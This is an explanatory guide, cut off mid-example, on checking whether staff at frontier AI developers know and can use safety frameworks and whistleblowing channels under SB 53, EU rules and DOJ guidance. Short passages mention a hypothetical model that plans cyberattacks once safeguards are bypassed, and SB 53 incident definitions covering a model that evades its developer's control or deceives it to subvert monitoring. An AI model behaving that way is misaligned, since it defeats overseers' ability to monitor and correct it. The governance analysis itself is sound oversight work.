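# Verifying that employees know and can use internal AI safety and whistleblowing policies

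## What it means for staff to know and be able to use a policy

In AI governance, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers have two kinds of written rules about danger. A safety framework sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its models, what safeguards it applies and who decides. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff may report wrongdoing or danger, to whom, and with what protection against retaliation. Retaliation is any disadvantage imposed on a person for raising a concern. Reporting channels are the routes a report can take. They can be internal, such as a manager, a compliance team or an anonymous hotline, or external, such as a regulator.

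A company's AI safety and whistleblowing policies depend on each other. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework among the AI safety concerns that staff may escalate. An engineer who has never read the framework will struggle to recognise a breach of it, even if she knows the hotline well.

Both documents can sit on a company's intranet for years without most staff knowing what is in them. Verification means finding out whether this has happened. The checker, who may be an internal auditor, an outside auditor, a regulator or a researcher, gathers evidence on what staff know and what they could do with that knowledge.

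### Why employees often see a danger first

Developers test their models, and often use them internally, before release. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on how AI companies treat internal critics, says that serious dangers may emerge during that time, and that the public can probably learn only from insiders whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that often only the people who helped create a model have the expertise to identify its risks.

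In one hypothetical case, a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks if its safeguards are bypassed, which takes only a little manipulation. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, then misrepresents the test results in public. People who saw the evaluation can compare it with the public statement, which is all that outsiders have. But it is uncertain whether the company has broken any law, so an employee who thinks whistleblowing means reporting crimes might never connect the policy with what she has seen.

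Staff do share worries of this kind with each other. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". But the members of a group chat have no duty to investigate a concern or reply to it.

Employees can also be wrong. Most see only their own part of the work, and executives legitimately fear that staff will give away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. Both are reasons for a channel in which someone competent can sort the reports. Some evidence suggests that people will try such a channel first. AIWI's *AI Companies* is an appeal by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative for developers to publish their policies. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial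 regulator, showing that three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisations. Their reports had succeeded, mostly in a long-regulated field, so the share among AI staff could well differ.

### Five conditions that are easy to confuse

Before a company can expect an employee to report a danger under a policy, five things should be true: the company has delivered the policy to her, she knows it exists, she understands it, she can carry out its steps, and she is willing to do so. Companies tend to have plenty of evidence of delivery because it is easy to collect, and they can mistake it for evidence of the other four.

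A policy can fail to reach staff for mundane reasons. If a compliance team sends out its notice every January, a researcher who joins in February hears nothing for eleven months. A review of records will catch this. The checker compares the list of recipients with the payroll and the register of contractors to find anyone who was left off.

An employee may have received a policy and not know it exists. She might click through it on her first day with other onboarding documents. Asked a year later where she could raise a concern about a model anonymously, she might answer that she doesn't think the company has anything like that. Her employer can't detect this from records and needs an awareness check, which is a survey or test of what staff know about a policy.

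Understanding a policy is harder than knowing that it exists. Suppose an engineer knows about the whistleblowing policy but wrongly believes that it covers only illegal acts. He discovers that his team has skipped a test promised in the safety framework, but says nothing because no law seems to be at stake. A survey question about whether he has heard of the policy would miss his mistake, but a knowledge test based on a short scenario would reveal it. Understanding can also go out of date. OpenAI (2024) published a three-page version of its policy with no separate procedure for AI safety concerns. The thirteen-page 2026 version added one, so an employee who had learned only the earlier version would not know about it.

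The reporting channel can also fail. A contractor may decide to use the anonymous hotline but find that the link in the policy opens only on a part of the company network that contractors cannot reach. An accessibility review, which checks whether staff can find, open and understand the policy when they need it, will uncover this problem if the checker works from a contractor's account. To learn whether anyone reads the inbox, the checker can send a test report, a trial concern that goes through the channel to see whether it works as promised.

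Finally, an employee may know all of this and still not report a concern. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Interviews and anonymous surveys can detect such expectations, but a test report cannot, because the person who sends it does not face those consequences.

The conditions do not always fail in this order. An employee may hear of the hotline from a colleague without having received the policy, and fear can keep people from learning about the policy at all. Another of AIWI's respondents found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and a former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on them. These are a few anonymous remarks that a campaigning organisation collected, so they do not show how common the problem is. But a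 low score on an awareness check may mean that staff avoid the subject because they are afraid, and in that case more training will not help much.

### What a signature proves

A hypothetical AI developer has 2,000 employees and 300 contractors. Of the employees, 200 are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which makes them "covered employees" protected by SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Once a year the developer sends its employees a notice of their rights, and 1,960 of them have signed it. An acknowledgment is a signed or clicked statement like this, confirming that an employee has received a policy or notice. The compliance team can report a 98 per cent acknowledgment rate to the board.

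Even as a measure of delivery, this figure can mislead. Forty employees have not signed. If all forty are covered employees, only 160 of the 200 people who most need the notice have signed, or 80 per cent. The figure also counts only employees. The 1,960 signatures equal about 85 per cent of everyone who works there, including contractors.

The figure provides no evidence about the other four conditions. An acknowledgment shows that someone opened a page on a certain day and clicked. The record is the same whether the employee studied the notice for half an hour or just wanted to stop the reminder emails. Training completion has the same weakness, since the system records that the employee reached the last slide. Many courses end with a quiz, which is a kind of awareness check, but it usually measures recall a few minutes after the answers were on the screen. When there is a quiz, the first-attempt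 scores are the evidence, and the completion rate adds nothing to them.

Acknowledgments are still useful because a company may need to prove that it gave notice, and it can follow up with the forty people who haven't signed. But the acknowledgment rate can't distinguish a workplace where nearly everyone could report a danger from one where hardly anyone would. Suppose that three-quarters of the invented developer's 1,960 signatories remember that the policy exists (1,470 people). Two-thirds of those understand it (980), four-fifths of those could file a report without help (784), and half of those would be willing to (392). These fractions are made up, and none looks scandalous on its own. Together, they leave fewer than one in five employees who remember and understand the policy and are able and willing to report, even though the acknowledgment rate is 98 per cent.

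### The OpenAI exit agreements

An employee can meet all these conditions for the whistleblowing policy and still be mistaken about her freedom to speak because of other documents she has signed. The best-known case in the AI industry came to light at OpenAI in May 2024.

In April 2024, OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock channel for anonymous concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Staff who heard about it might reasonably have believed that they could criticise the company's handling of risk without being penalised. On 17 May, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they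 had already earned in the company. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature and that of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to the extracts that Hasnain reproduces, one letter with Kwon's signature gave leavers 60 days to sign a "release of claims agreement" if they wanted to keep their units, and Kwon acknowledged to staff that the provision dated from 2019. The signatures put Altman's account in doubt, but if it is true, the chief executive himself would have failed a check of whether he knew what was in the company's exit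 documents.

OpenAI changed course within a week of the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, except where these were mutual. Kwon apologised. Bullock and Arnold note that the promise did not change the law, so any developer could propose similar terms again, and that a threat to sue can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail. For a checker, this deterrent effect matters more than whether the clause is enforceable, because an employee decides whether to speak based on what she fears the contract means.

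On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection did not solve this, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter called on developers to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes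 have failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

The list of signatories is evidence about staff's willingness to speak openly. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, twelve days after the company wrote to staff that it was lifting the restrictions. They may have had several reasons, but the message was evidently not enough to make them comfortable signing by name.

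Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, and one of them said the contracts had signalled to employees that the company did not want them talking to federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that a spokesperson answered that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures. An employee would therefore have had to reckon with both the contracts and the policy. OpenAI published the policy that October. Under the 2026 revision, staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

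Staff also draw conclusions from how a company acts. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reports the company's position that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, as reported in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI had invited to investigate a security incident. He says the company faulted how he communicated with METR.

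The public evidence does not show who is right, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees must decide anyway, since some of them may soon have concerns of their own. A checker could at least test whether the policies were clear by asking people in similar jobs what they may share with an outside evaluator and comparing their answers. Willingness to report would need to be measured again, because a survey from September would be a poor guide to what staff would dare to report in late October, even if the policy had not changed.

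## Deciding what staff must know

Staff will not remember every detail of a thirteen-page policy, and testing them on all of it would mostly measure memory. A checker therefore begins by choosing what matters and writing it down as testable statements. A testable statement describes what a person in a particular role knows or can do, precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false. "A security engineer can open the anonymous reporting page from her own laptop within five minutes" is testable, but "Staff are aware of the whistleblowing policy" is not, because almost any result would be compatible with it.

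Each statement also needs a correct answer and a source for it. The rules on reporting AI dangers come from statutes, voluntary codes and company documents that differ in small ways, and staff would learn any mistakes in the answer key.

### Who must hear about SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The checker needs to determine early which group a company belongs to, because only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, counted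 OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Models trained since then may have changed the count. We will assume the invented developer is a large one.

The statute requires every frontier developer to give its covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities, and describes two ways to do so. The developer can display a notice in every workplace at all times, give an equivalent notice to each new covered employee, and periodically send one to covered employees who work remotely. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and ensure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

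Displaying the notice requires no signatures, while the annual notice requires one from every covered employee. The invented developer's 98 per cent acknowledgment rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it has complied. The annual notice falls short if even one of the 40 people who haven't signed is among the developer's 200 covered employees, but not if all 40 work in sales and catering. The compliance team should report the figure for the 200 separately.

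It is less clear who the 200 are, because the statute doesn't specify how directly an employee must be responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may end up deciding. Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the whistleblower provisions. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that they replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee".

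A checker can't resolve the ambiguity but can test everyone who might be covered. Suppose the invented developer reached its figure of 200 on a narrow reading, and a broad reading would add 150 security engineers. Testing the engineers as well would take a few hours of staff time. If the company leaves them out and a court later adopts the broad reading, 150 people will have had rights that nobody explained to them. It also makes sense to ask employees whether they think they are covered, because an employee who doesn't know which group she is in can't tell which protections she has.

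### What staff can report, and to whom

SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

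A test shouldn't ask staff to recite this threshold. An engineer who finds a frightening result can't calculate whether it threatens slightly more or slightly fewer than 50 people, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from reporting. A scenario is more useful because it can test whether she would recognise a plausible case and ask for advice.

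Covered employees can also report violations of the law's transparency rules. Those rules require large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so whistleblowers need to know what their employer's framework says. The engineer who kept quiet about a skipped test because he thought no law was at stake may therefore be wrong about the law too, if he works at a large frontier developer in California. He can report it even if he isn't a covered employee, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law and tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

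The choice of recipient matters more than staff are likely to realise. For covered employees, SB 53 names as recipients the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, and it includes a sympathetic senior researcher in another team only if that researcher is a covered employee with that authority.

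California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is not on the list either. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, so an employee could reasonably assume that she should send her warning there. If she reports a violation of the law, the general whistleblower law should protect her, since the office is a government agency. If she warns of a danger that breaks no law, she would be safer going to the Attorney General, who also operates a whistleblower hotline that the statute expressly opens to covered employees.

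Managers need to know the same list so that they can recognize a disclosure and avoid retaliating against the person who made it. When an engineer mentions a danger to her manager in their weekly meeting, she may have made a legally protected disclosure, even if neither of them thought of it as a report. If he then marks her down for being "negative" in her next review, he may have retaliated against her.

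A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, to report violations of the law. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on the status of the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

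A monthly update can reach an anonymous person only if she has a way to collect it, such as a case number that opens a web page. The statute leaves the method to the company, so the checker should ask covered employees how they would read a reply without giving their names. Staff should also know before they write that what they put in the form may go to the top of the company in the quarterly reports, and that in a team of four people the details of an experiment can identify the author. They should know too that a report accusing the chief executive will not go to him in the quarterly reports, since anyone who thinks it will has a good reason to stay silent.

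### Incident deadlines

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the authorities, and the employee's part is to make sure the right people inside the company find out in time. The California Legislature gave developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

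An answer key can easily get the reporting rules wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's summary describes both deadlines as applying to reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the statute leaves the choice of authority open for urgent reports. A quiz based on the summary would wrongly reject "call the police" as an answer in an urgent case.

The statute also contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition that determines who is a covered employee includes a theft of model weights that results only in damage to or loss of property, while the one that determines what a company must report to the state requires that the theft cause death or bodily injury. A theft that cost a developer a lot of money but hurt nobody would therefore fall within the work of its covered employees but would not, by itself, start the 15-day reporting period. Both definitions include a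 model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This is probably the kind of incident that research staff are most likely to encounter first.

European commitments set different deadlines. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send regulators an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.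 The theft in the earlier example might have to be reported within five days in Europe but not at all in California.

Few researchers will remember all of this, and they don't need to. SB 53 does not define when a company "discovers" an incident, so a cautious developer should assume that the deadline runs from when any responsible employee understands what has happened. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer finds evidence of an incident at six on a Friday evening and decides to raise it at Monday's team meeting. If the 15-day deadline applies, she will have used nearly three days of it by then. If the 24-hour deadline applies, she will have missed it on Saturday evening. A simple internal rule that anyone who suspects an incident must contact the incident team the same day works under either law. The developer can easily test whether employees know the rule by asking whom they would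 call on a Friday night. The managers and lawyers who run the incident team do need to know the deadlines.

### Duties to inform and duties to test

SB 53 requires a developer to inform its covered employees of their rights, but not to check whether they understand them. A company could meet the notice requirement with a clear, prominent poster even if no employee read it.

Under European whistleblowing law, too, an employer can meet its duties to set up reporting channels and explain how to report without testing what employees know. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of breaches of the Act. National laws under the directive require employers with 50 or more workers to set up internal channels, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employers must also provide clear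 and easily accessible information about reporting to outside authorities.

The Code of Practice comes closer to calling for a test. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the European Commission text gives seven example indicators of one. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Others are that staff actively use the internal channels, that the company acts appropriately on reports, and that it informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year.

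These are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory that has never surveyed its staff could point to other evidence. But a signatory that relies on the survey indicator faces a demanding standard, because meeting it depends on the survey's results. If half the staff say they would be afraid to speak, the signatory does not meet the indicator, however carefully it ran the survey.

ISO 37002, the 2021 international standard on whistleblowing management systems, recommends that organisations make staff aware of the whistleblowing policy and how to report, train them, and monitor how well the system performs. These guidelines are not binding on developers. They are most useful to a checker as a reminder that staff awareness must be kept up as people join and policies change.

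The most detailed questions about testing come from American prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps them judge whether a company's efforts to prevent misconduct were effective, which affects whether they bring charges and what penalty they seek. It suggests asking how the company confirms that employees know how to access relevant policies, and whether it tracks which policies attract attention. Prosecutors may also ask whether employees learned the material covered in training, and what the company did about those who failed all or part of the test. They may ask whether the company tests whether employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it ever tracks a hotline report from start to finish.

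One group of questions covers whether "gatekeepers", people with approval authority or certification responsibilities, know what misconduct to look for and when and how to escalate concerns. At an AI developer, the people who approve a model's release are gatekeepers. They should probably face harder questions about the safety framework than anyone else, since what happens when a colleague reports a skipped test may depend on whether they recognise the omission as a breach.

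The department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula, and a company that never comes under criminal investigation may never have to answer them. They give companies an incentive to test staff but don't legally require it. In December 2026, the department issued further guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. Frontier developers now have to take both documents into account.

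A developer can also commit itself to testing staff without meaning to. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches the "internal governance practices" that ensure the framework is implemented. If the company writes there that it tests every researcher's knowledge of the framework once a year, it must do so, because it can face the civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company is implementing the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable. A company that tells the public its staff understand the framework could more easily defend that statement as reasonable if it had checked. Unfortunately, these rules also give a cautious company a reason to leave promises of testing out of its framework.

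### What company policies promise

Most employees with a concern will read their company's policy and few will read the statute, so many of the correct test answers should come from the policy. OpenAI promises that staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and it is worth testing managers in particular on this promise. A manager who responds to an external report with "you should have come to me" contradicts the policy, and his team will remember his response better than the written rule.

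In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. It also promised a way to escalate reports about that officer's conduct to members of the board. A good question for Anthropic's staff would be whom they would tell if they thought the officer was ignoring the policy. Their answers would be checked against the version in force on the day of the test.

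Google's public code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policies or the law. Google DeepMind has a separate Frontier Safety Framework, and an engineer there might reasonably wonder whether it counts as a company policy under the code. If ten of her colleagues gave five different answers, the problem would lie in the documents, and more training would not help.

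Writing the answer key therefore also tests the policy. If a checker with a week and access to lawyers can't establish whether contractors may use the hotline, a contractor who has discovered something worrying is unlikely to work it out in ten minutes. The company should fix the policy before testing anyone on it.

### The case against teaching only internal channels

A serious objection to this testing is that the company chooses what its staff learn, and it would usually rather hear about a problem before a regulator does. If its training and quizzes concentrate on the internal hotline, employees may report in the way that gives them the weakest legal protection.

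The case of Paul Somers supports the objection. Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected violations of securities law to senior management, but not to the SEC. The company dismissed him. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. Somers had done what much corporate training recommends. An older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports at publicly traded companies, but on less generous terms.

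The ruling concerns securities law, which is irrelevant to many AI safety concerns but might apply to some. For example, if a developer misled investors about the results of a safety test, an employee who told only her manager would be in much the same position as Somers.

SB 53 weakens the objection for covered employees, who may choose between internal and external recipients. The statute protects an internal disclosure if it goes to one of the recipients it lists. In court, once an employee shows that her disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

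The Institute for Law & AI identified a gap in SB 53's protection. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it, which is a higher standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel exactly as the company taught her and have no claim under SB 53 if her identity came out and the company punished her.

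The objection is strongest for contractors. According to the institute, neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers them, although someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Developers often give contractors safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If the invented developer teaches its 300 contractors to use the hotline without telling them about this lack of protection, it is encouraging them to take a risk that they may not know about. Europe's whistleblower directive, by contrast, covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers.

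Staff should still know how to use the internal channel, which is often the fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but they should be tested on external routes as well. The Justice Department already suggests that prosecutors ask whether a company trains employees on external whistleblower programmes and on the laws that protect people who use them. The checker should also review the company's existing quizzes for bias. If a quiz accepts only "tell your manager" as the response to a suspected breach of the safety framework, it teaches staff that lawful external reporting is a mistake.

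### Testable statements for each role

The statements below would suit the invented developer. A real company would need to adapt them to its own policy and the places where its staff work.

| Role | Testable statement | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Can open the current whistleblowing policy and safety framework from their own account within five minutes | Company policy; U.S. Department of Justice questions on access |
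| All staff | Recognise, in a short scenario, that skipping a test promised in the safety framework is reportable, and can name a channel for it | Safety framework; SB 53 |
| All staff | Can name one outside authority and know that they may go there without telling the company first | Company policy; California whistleblower law |
| Covered employees | Know that the company regards them as covered, and can find their latest notice of rights | SB 53 |
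| Covered employees | Can pick out, from a list of possible recipients, those to whom SB 53 protects a disclosure | SB 53 |
| Covered employees | Can explain how to report anonymously and collect the monthly update without giving a name | SB 53; company policy |
| Covered employees | Would contact the incident team on the day they suspect a critical safety incident, including at weekends | Company rule, set to meet the legal deadlines |
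| Managers | Recognise that a danger mentioned in an ordinary meeting may be a protected disclosure, and know where to take it | SB 53; company policy |
| Managers who approve releases or handle incidents | Can tell a 24-hour case from a 15-day case, and know who decides when the safety framework has been breached | SB 53; safety framework |
| Contractors | Can open the reporting channel from a contractor's account | Company policy |
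| Contractors | Know whether the law where they work protects them, and what the company has promised them beyond it | Institute for Law & AI; the contract |

Some of these statements may have no right answer yet. If the invented developer has no rule about contacting the incident team at weekends, the checker can identify that problem before questioning any staff. The last statement raises a different problem, because a contractor in California who answers it correctly may become less willing to report. The developer could change that by promising contractors, in their contracts, the same protection from retaliation that its employees have.

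## Testing whether staff can find and understand the policy

Most of the statements in the table depend on employees being able to reach and understand the right document. An accessibility review tests whether they can. The checker first works alone through the company's documents and links, then watches staff use them.

In January 2017, members of the Health Care Compliance Association (HCCA) and staff of the US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) pooled many measures for American health care organizations in a guide, HCCA-OIG's *Measuring Compliance Program Effectiveness* (2017). To measure access, it proposes reviewing the intranet link to the code of conduct, testing whether a keyword search finds the policies, asking staff to show an interviewer where the policies are, and counting the "hits" on them. To check that staff can understand the policies, it sets a maximum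 tenth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 15- or 16-year-old, and suggests comprehension tests and interviews. It proposes testing the board and senior executives, as well as ordinary employees, on where the policies are and what they mean.

The participants warned against using the guide as a checklist or a standard. The guide lists what experienced people thought was worth measuring, but contains no evidence that staff at companies that score well report more dangers.

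### Checking every copy of the policy

The checker lists every place where staff might come across the policy. At the invented developer, these could include the intranet page, the staff handbook, the onboarding slides, the annual notice of rights, the contractors' portal, the public website and the company chatbot. Each may have a different version. If the legal team updates the intranet page but not the onboarding slides, new employees will learn the old rules.

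Out-of-date policies can be very common. Lewis and Phillips (2014), in *Report of a Survey on Whistleblowing Procedures in UK Universities*, looked at 143 universities and found that 81 of their policies (57 per cent) predated the 2013 changes to British whistleblowing law. Some universities had had only a few months to update their policies, but one of the changes removed the requirement that whistleblowers act in good faith, and the old wording can discourage people from reporting. Vandekerckhove and Rumyantseva (2014), in *Freedom to Speak Up*, analysed 21 policies from the National Health Service (NHS) and found that almost all still used phrases such as "good faith" or "genuine concern", and that three made such motives a condition of protection.

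A date on each copy makes old versions easier to spot. AB magazine's *Ethics codes fall short* reports that the Institute of Business Ethics recommends dating every version of a code and reviewing it at least every three years. Three years is probably too long between reviews for an AI developer, since OpenAI's policy grew from three pages to thirteen in about two years.

Links need checking even when the text is current. The version log in the University of Salford's *Whistleblowing Policy* (2026) records a 2014 update to a single web address, made after the government changed its list of outside bodies that can receive reports. A log like this shows that someone has maintained the links, but the checker should still click every one.

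The checker should also search for the policy using words that staff would use. Lewis and Phillips found 35 universities whose policy titles included "public interest disclosure" but not "whistleblowing", so a lecturer who searched those titles for "whistleblowing" would have found nothing. At an AI developer, the checker might try "report a safety problem", "anonymous" and "skipped test".

Translations and other formats can also be out of date, or hard to obtain discreetly. Cardiff University's *Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) is available in Welsh, but anyone who needs large print must contact the compliance and risk team, and so reveal an interest in whistleblowing before they can read the policy comfortably. Posting a large-print file beside the ordinary one would solve this.

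The UK National Audit Office's *Whistleblowing in the civil service* (2024) lists a policy that is accessible to people working overseas, agency staff, contractors and former staff as one of the things that work well. To test this, the checker needs to try the links to the policy from a contractor's account, from a phone outside the company network, and from a home computer with no company account. Former staff have only the last of these, because they lose access to the intranet when they leave, which is when they may feel freest to speak.

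Some people can open the policy and still conclude that it doesn't apply to them. One of the NHS policies referred throughout to "individuals directly employed by the Trust" and extended its scope only in the last paragraph, so a contractor who stopped after the first page would have thought it excluded him.

Staff may also skip the policy and go straight to the form. *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, found that health workers did not know the guidelines on reporting safety incidents. They said that they had no access to the guidelines or that the documents were too large. One doctor had read only the reporting form. The form should therefore state who will read the report, whether the sender can stay anonymous and how to collect a reply.

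### Watching staff look for the anonymous channel

The checker then gives each participant a short written situation, such as: "You have seen a test result that worries you. You want to raise it without anyone at the company learning that it came from you. Show me where you would go." The wording avoids "whistleblowing", "hotline" and the official name of the channel, because these would give away the right search term. Participants use their own laptops and accounts, get no help, and stop before they send anything.

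For each person, the checker records whether they reached the right page, how long it took, what they searched for and which wrong pages they opened. She also asks them to say when they think they have finished, to identify anyone who mistakes a wrong page for the right one. An employee who gives up knows that she hasn't found the channel and may look again later, but one who wrongly believes the human resources complaints form is anonymous could send a report with her name attached.

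Suppose the invented developer sets a limit of three minutes, and 9 of 15 employees find the anonymous channel in that time. The success rate is 60 per cent, but another 15 employees might have done better or worse. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true rate among all employees runs from about 36 to 80 per cent, so the number of the developer's 2,000 employees who could find the channel might be anywhere from about 700 to 1,600. The interval contains every possible true rate p for which the observed rate, 0.6, lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/15). The calculation assumes that the checker picked the 15 at random.

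A test this small can't establish whether most employees would succeed, but it can refute a claim that nearly all would. If 90 per cent of all employees would succeed, nine or fewer in a random group of 15 would do so in only about two of every thousand such tests.

Knowing where employees went wrong is often more useful than knowing what percentage failed. For example, four of the six employees who failed might have searched for "report a concern" and landed on the complaints form. The company could add a prominent link from that form to the anonymous channel the same afternoon, without knowing whether the problem affects 20 or 40 per cent of staff. The National Audit Office expects people to use whichever channel feels comfortable, and considers it good practice to redirect them quickly without making them feel ignored.

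A test with 15 people usually reveals common obstacles. An obstacle that affects a fifth of employees has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁵). One that affects one employee in fifty has only about a one in four chance, so the checker should seek out people who are likely to meet unusual problems, such as those who use screen readers. HCCA-OIG also recommends speaking to people with disabilities as well as reviewing the accessibility options.

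After a problem is fixed, the checker repeats the test with different people, because the original participants now know the answer. The result may still be too optimistic, because participants are calm and can guess that a channel exists when someone asks them to find it.

### How hard the text is to read

The Flesch-Kincaid grade in HCCA-OIG's guide estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand a text. It goes back to a 1975 report on readability formulas for US Navy enlisted personnel, which *Assessing the Readability of Policy Documents on the Digital Single Market* (2021) cites. The formula, as *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024) gives it, needs only two measurements:

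Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Imagine that the invented developer's policy contains this clause:

> Staff who learn of a possible departure from the safety framework should promptly tell the compliance function or report it anonymously through the online reporting system.

The sentence has 30 words and 60 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 19.7. An American student finishes a bachelor's degree after about grade 16. The developer could rewrite the clause like this:

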